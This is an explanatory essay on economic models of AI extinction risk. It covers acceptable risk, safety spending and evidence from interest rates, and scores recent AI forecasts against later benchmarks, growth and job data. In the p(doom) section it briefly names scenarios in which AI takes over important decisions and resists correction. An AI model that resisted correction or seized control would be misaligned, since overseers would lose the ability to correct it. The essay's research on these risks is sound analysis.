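When γ is 2, infinite wealth is worth a risk of only 7.1% because there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. If an average American's life today scores 6 on the model's scale, no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Going from 6 to 7 for ever would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, once later years are discounted, so the acceptable risk is half as large.

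The benefit of longer lives has no such limit. In the model, halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more even if consumption never changes, and that alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction. Even a cautious society could therefore rationally accept a large chance of extinction in return for cures for cancer and heart disease.

The result depends on treating extinction as a large number of individual deaths. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse than this, and that view would lower the acceptable risks. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer, although waiting would often be better than accepting the risk now or refusing it for ever.

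Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on how AI affects the death rate. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would benefit from living longer.

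### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes instead that somebody will build the AI regardless. It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to reduce a roughly 0.3% risk of death. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head.

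How much a country should spend on reducing extinction risk from AI depends on how much risk the money removes. In his main calibration, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period. He assumes that half of that risk is avoidable in principle, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. He sets γ to 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

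The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or around $13,400 per American per year. That lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones changes one assumption at a time, the best share of GDP to spend ranges from 5.9%, if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable, to 29.5%, if the calculation also includes a future generation as large as the present one.

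He then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but in a third of them the best policy was to spend nothing, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, since nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes. The Covid comparison doesn't help, because staying at home was a known way to avoid infection. Jones also concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to give up in the pandemic. His case for spending at least 1% is much stronger than his case for 15.8%, because it holds across a wide range of guesses about effectiveness.

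### A society that accepts almost no risk

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They break the probability of doom into four steps: transformative AI arrives, it takes over important decisions, its goals conflict with human wellbeing, or its goals start out good but later go wrong and it resists correction. If each step has a 50% chance, the total is:

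(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 19%

They match combinations like this to well-known people's estimates, but stress that the individual numbers are only illustrations.

Their main question is how much extinction risk a benevolent planner, deciding on behalf of everyone, would accept in return for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) With γ of 1 the limit is about 45%, and with γ of 2 it is roughly 0.001%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would go ahead only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

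The 0.28% limit is far below Jones's figures, mainly because the model behind it implicitly places a much higher value on life. The published limits imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which the model treats life as no better than death. A year of life is then worth roughly 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value and leaving everything else unchanged would raise the limit to about 16%. The 0.28% therefore depends too much on this one assumption to represent the risk that economics considers acceptable. The sensitivity to γ is better supported, since both papers find it.

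Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with a γ of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year for ever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30% a year would make up the loss in about seven years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

### A test using interest rates

The papers discussed so far assume a probability. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) tries to infer one from financial markets.

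People who expect to be much richer save less, which pushes interest rates up. People who expect to die soon also save less, unless they care about somebody who will survive them. Share prices are a worse guide to whether investors expect transformative AI, because faster growth might raise them while extinction would make shares worthless.

The basic formula for the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate is:

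real interest rate = impatience + (growth ÷ willingness to shift consumption over time)

If impatience is 1% a year and willingness to shift consumption over time is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and explosive growth of 30% gives 31%. A yearly risk of extinction adds to impatience, so it also raises the rate.

Chow and colleagues support the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds and long-range forecasts from 89 countries. Real rates tended to be higher when people expected more growth. None of the forecasts came close to 30% growth, though, so the evidence covers only ordinary variation in expected growth.

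Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, when real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. It reached 3.02% on 20 August (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026), and the ten-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

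Under the formula above, a real interest rate of 3% corresponds to growth of 2% a year. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that central banks' fight against inflation probably explains much of the rise in rates since the pandemic, and that technology companies' borrowing for data centres is probably adding to it. The rise therefore need not reflect beliefs about AI's long-run effects. He thinks that rates are evidence against growth of 10% or more within the next decade or two, but that it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expect growth of 5%.

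### What the test can miss

Interest rates respond strongly only if investors are close to certain that AI will bring extinction or great wealth. Suppose they see a 10% chance that a bond's payment in 30 years will be useless to them, because they will be dead or so rich that more money hardly matters. They should pay about 10% less for the bond, which raises its yearly return by only 0.35 percentage points. A 5% chance, the AI researchers' median for extinction or a similar outcome, would add less than 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from everything else that moves interest rates. Even a 50% chance would add only 2.3 points.

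The link between growth and saving could also fail. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers several different things. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, money could remain as useful to the rich, who would then have no reason to save less. The same could happen if people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. These objections apply to the prediction about growth but not to the one about extinction.

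Uncertainty, by contrast, pushes real interest rates down. A worker who thinks AI might either make her rich or take her job has a reason to save more, because she would need the money most if she lost her job. If enough people save more for this reason, real rates could fall even while average growth expectations rise.

Interest rates appear to fall on AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress. In an earlier version, they used a simple model to interpret the falls as lower expectations of consumption growth. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet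 on AI*, argue that investors need not have become more pessimistic about growth. If economists disagree about whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates, the level of rates is weak evidence of what investors expect from AI.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) strengthens the test by assuming that households which are wealthy when transformative AI arrives will control more of it. People would then compete to build up wealth beforehand, and lenders would demand much higher returns, around 10–16% in the paper's main scenarios. Present rates are far lower, so few investors can be acting on such a belief.

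### What the models add to the surveys

These papers show that economists can take extinction seriously within standard economics. *The AI Dilemma* was published in 2024 in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a leading journal. The papers also show that a risk far too small to affect a median growth forecast can justify very large spending.

These models make the lack of a survey figure for economists' own estimates of extinction risk more important, because the best policy can depend on differences between small probabilities. Under Jones's baseline assumptions about spending, it is best to spend nothing on reducing the risk if the ten-year probability of extinction is below about 0.24%. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, or roughly 0.4% a decade if the risk is spread evenly, and Jones's formula then gives spending of between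 5% and 6% of GDP. The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% comes to about 0.05% a decade, for which the formula gives zero. Economists' estimates could fall on either side of the 0.24% threshold.

The models can't show which side is right. Jones cites the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers and chooses a lower figure, 1%, to be conservative. His figure is therefore a cautious version of the AI researchers' estimates rather than an economist's forecast.

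Chow and colleagues say economists are, on average, less pessimistic than AI researchers about existential risk. They cite a survey by Anton Korinek and others that was still forthcoming in 2023. They report the survey's median dates for the arrival of human-level machine intelligence, before 2050 among AI researchers and after 2070 among economists, but give no probability of extinction for either group.

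## The forecasts set against events so far

Most of the surveys' forecasts are for 2030 or later, but some questions about AI's abilities already have answers, and official figures on growth and work come out regularly. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. The economic figures have changed much less, and AI is only one possible reason for the changes.

### The first scores from the 2022 tournament

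The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four results in AI. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

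| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been right and the four results independent, all four would have happened together about once in 32,000 tries. With the experts' probabilities, it would have been once in 500. But the same advances in language models led to all four results, so they were not independent, and each group's error was closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

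The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both fields, which made them more accurate than experts on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

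Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. This somewhat supports economists who start from the recent average, since five-year GDP growth usually changes slowly. But the rules did well partly because many questions covered slow-moving quantities or rare events, and they would fail if AI broke the trend. None of these scores measures how accurate economists are.

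### Forecasts that events have overtaken

LEAP's mixed panel, about a fifth of them economists, has made similar mistakes more recently. In late 2025 it forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out under the post that this score meant solving only five of 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points.

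Mathematics produced a bigger surprise. The panel gave about a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. A proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was made with AI in November 2026. Only 23% of the experts had predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

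LEAP also asked about the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from how long each task takes people. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted rate is 80%.

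In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Horizons have grown much longer since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's best-known horizons are for 50% success, so the 80% horizon is probably well short of a week. If the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it was about 11 hours by late November. Naam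 (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a higher estimate of 26.7 hours for 1 September, reconstructed from models' scores on a separate capabilities index.

Both figures are more than three times the panel's forecast, and both exceed eight hours, a level that the median expert gave only an even chance of being reached by 2030. Neither is a METR measurement. The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

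These examples probably exaggerate how badly the panel has done. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be settled early only if it happens, so the first forecasts to be settled are mostly those that were too cautious. Questions settled on a fixed date, like those in the tournament, don't have this bias, and forecasters underestimated AI on those too.

### How close AI is to the survey's scenarios

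Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 with concrete examples, which makes a rough comparison possible four years early.

| Kind of work | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance work | Half of one-day software jobs | Almost all five-day software jobs | Better than all freelance software engineers | 41.3% of projects of many kinds |
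| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a good PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but poor judgement on open-ended tasks |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory | Unscrew bottle caps in demonstrations |

The freelance figure comes from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes real paid projects at least as well as a human professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025 and later reached 15.8%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some of the increase comes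 from the Center's upgrades to the software around the models, though a firm hiring an AI freelancer benefits from that software too.

A model that scores 41.3% still fails most projects, so it is much less reliable than the scenarios require. Models did worse on other tests of real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

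Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the benchmarks are misleading. His ratios imply that the 80% horizon on the companies' own work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of the gap with the benchmarks may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection he addresses in an addendum. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But that seems unlikely to explain a gap between minutes and a whole day. METR itself warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result.

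Robots are furthest behind. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites Anthropic's report that the model can control robots on tasks it was never trained for, including solving a puzzle cube. This is still far from doing housework in an unfamiliar home.

AI has passed the slow scenario in mathematics and probably in software, but its robotics and reliability are closer to that scenario than to the moderate one. The average economist in the main study gave slow progress a 39% chance, which now looks too high for cognitive work. Respondents were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would choose in 2030 as the best overall match, so weak robotics could still lead the panel to choose a slower one.

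### Growth, productivity and participation

The median economist expected GDP to grow by an average of 2.5% a year over 2025–29, or 3.3% with rapid AI progress. US growth rose from 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 to 4.3% in the third, a bigger change than the gap between the economists' forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

Two years of ordinary growth would not rule out much either. If growth in 2025 and 2026 matches the recent average of 2.39%, the 2.5% forecast would be correct if growth then averaged 2.6% a year from 2027 to 2029, and the 3.3% forecast would be correct if it averaged 3.9%.

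Productivity data show no sign of an AI boom yet. TFP grew by 0.8% in 2025, slightly below its recent average and below the 1.2% that the median economist forecast for 2030, but a single year's figure is weak evidence.

Participation has changed more noticeably, falling from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61.8% in November 2026, a difference of about 2.2 million people. The rate fell by a little over 0.4 percentage points a year. With slow AI progress, the median economist expected it to fall by an average of less than 0.15 points a year to 2050. With rapid progress, the forecast of about 59% for 2030 implies a fall of at least 0.6 points a year. The recent fall is closer to the rapid path, but ageing and lower immigration also reduce participation, and an average over the years to 2050 is a crude guide to any two of them.

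### How far AI has spread

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. These figures count any use, from drafting emails with a chatbot to rebuilding a firm's operations, so they are better evidence of how many firms use AI than of how extensively they use it.

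Software is the best place to look for what happens next, because the industry adopted AI early and heavily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

The bottleneck model from the section on growth can produce these numbers. Suppose a release needs coding and other work, such as deciding what to build and testing it, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If coding starts as 36% of the cost, then 2.8 times as much coding with no change in the rest raises releases by 30%:

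1 ÷ (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) = 1.30

Even unlimited free code would raise releases by only 56%, unless programmers moved to the other tasks or AI took those over too. The 36% is just the value that fits, and extra code is not always useful. But the example shows how a very large improvement in one task can lead to a smaller improvement for customers, even without regulation or slow management.

Anthropic, which tracks what people use its Claude models for, gives more ordinary reasons why use falls short of what is technically possible, including legal limits, the need for particular software and the time people spend checking results. For example, a language model could in theory speed up the authorisation of repeat prescriptions, but Anthropic has not seen people using Claude for this.

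### Jobs

The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI became widespread. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. Pay in the exposed jobs rose, which could mean that firms now prefer a few experienced people, or just that average pay rises when a firm stops hiring its lowest-paid staff.

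Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it had no clear link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. This seriously weakens the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then hire fewer graduates. AI could still have contributed to the decline if firms stopped hiring because they expected to automate later, or because they had lost business to competitors that had already automated. Karger and colleagues, who summarise both studies, also cite Gimbel and colleagues, who found the overall mix of occupations broadly stable, and Davis, who found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged since late 2022 but that wages there had not fallen.

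In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US gave a larger estimate, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. They calculated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the two organizations name AI as a possible cause.

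The 700,000 is a change in recorded employment, whereas the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The timing counts against AI as the main cause, since in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few firms could have replaced anyone with it. AI could more plausibly explain why hiring has stayed weak. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, which may turn out too optimistic.

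In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI could push total unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The rate was 4% in November 2026.

### Slow diffusion or early acceleration

Economists who emphasise slow adoption would expect fast progress in AI with little effect on national statistics, but the first years of an acceleration would look the same. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2025 and its contribution doubles every year, reaching 1.6 points in 2029. In 2026 it would add 0.2 points, too little to detect. The data so far would look the same if AI instead added a steady 0.2 points every year.

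The result for the survey's 2030 question might not distinguish the doubling path from the steady path either. With other growth at 2%, the doubling path averages 2.6% over the five years and the steady path 2.2%, a gap that one recession could hide. The paths differ by 1.4 points in 2029 alone, so the yearly figures will be more informative than the five-year average used to score the forecasts.

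Other evidence could distinguish the two explanations sooner:

- **Output in heavily exposed industries.** If AI is removing the bottlenecks, software releases should start to catch up with coding activity. A gap that stays this wide for several more years would favour slow diffusion.
- **Very small, very valuable companies.** New firms staffed by AI could grow without waiting for old ones to reorganise. LEAP asked when three companies with no more than five employees each would be worth at least $10 billion apiece. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and an even chance by the end of 2032.
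- **Performance on messy work.** An acceleration that reaches the whole economy requires AI to do the tasks that METR, Hong and Naam describe as its weak points. If horizons on companies' real work lengthen as quickly as those on benchmarks, the case for slow diffusion gets weaker.
- **The speed of AI research itself.** If AI is speeding up its own development, each generation should arrive faster than the last.

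METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers some evidence on research speed. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, each with one of two AI models assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with only one task, and AI does best on tasks like this one, where results are easy to measure. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

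If so, the effect is hard to see in the time horizons. The reported doubling time has shortened by 10%, from about four months to 3.6, and ErnestScribbler's alternative methods could produce a change nearly as large. Companies may be using faster research to keep up a pace that would otherwise have slowed.

### Why nobody can score the catastrophe forecasts yet

No AI catastrophe has occurred, but almost everyone predicted that, so it barely helps show which forecasts are better. The LEAP panel's median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If one forecaster gave the first figure and another gave the second, someone who trusts them equally now should be only 50.2% confident in the first forecaster if no catastrophe has occurred by 2030. If none has occurred by 2050, for which the medians are 1% and 5%, that confidence would rise only to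 51%.

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 settled questions gives little guidance on whose estimates of long-term risks to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their risk estimates. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

Capability results can still change a risk estimate indirectly. Someone who accepts the LEAP panel's view that rapid progress is more dangerous, and who now thinks slow progress is less likely, should be more worried. But the panel's risk estimates are untested. Superforecasters' larger errors about benchmarks also don't show that their low risk estimates are wrong, because they may doubt that AI would kill a tenth of humanity even if it became very capable.

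The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. They include labour force participation in rich countries and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that statement a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The institute will then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.
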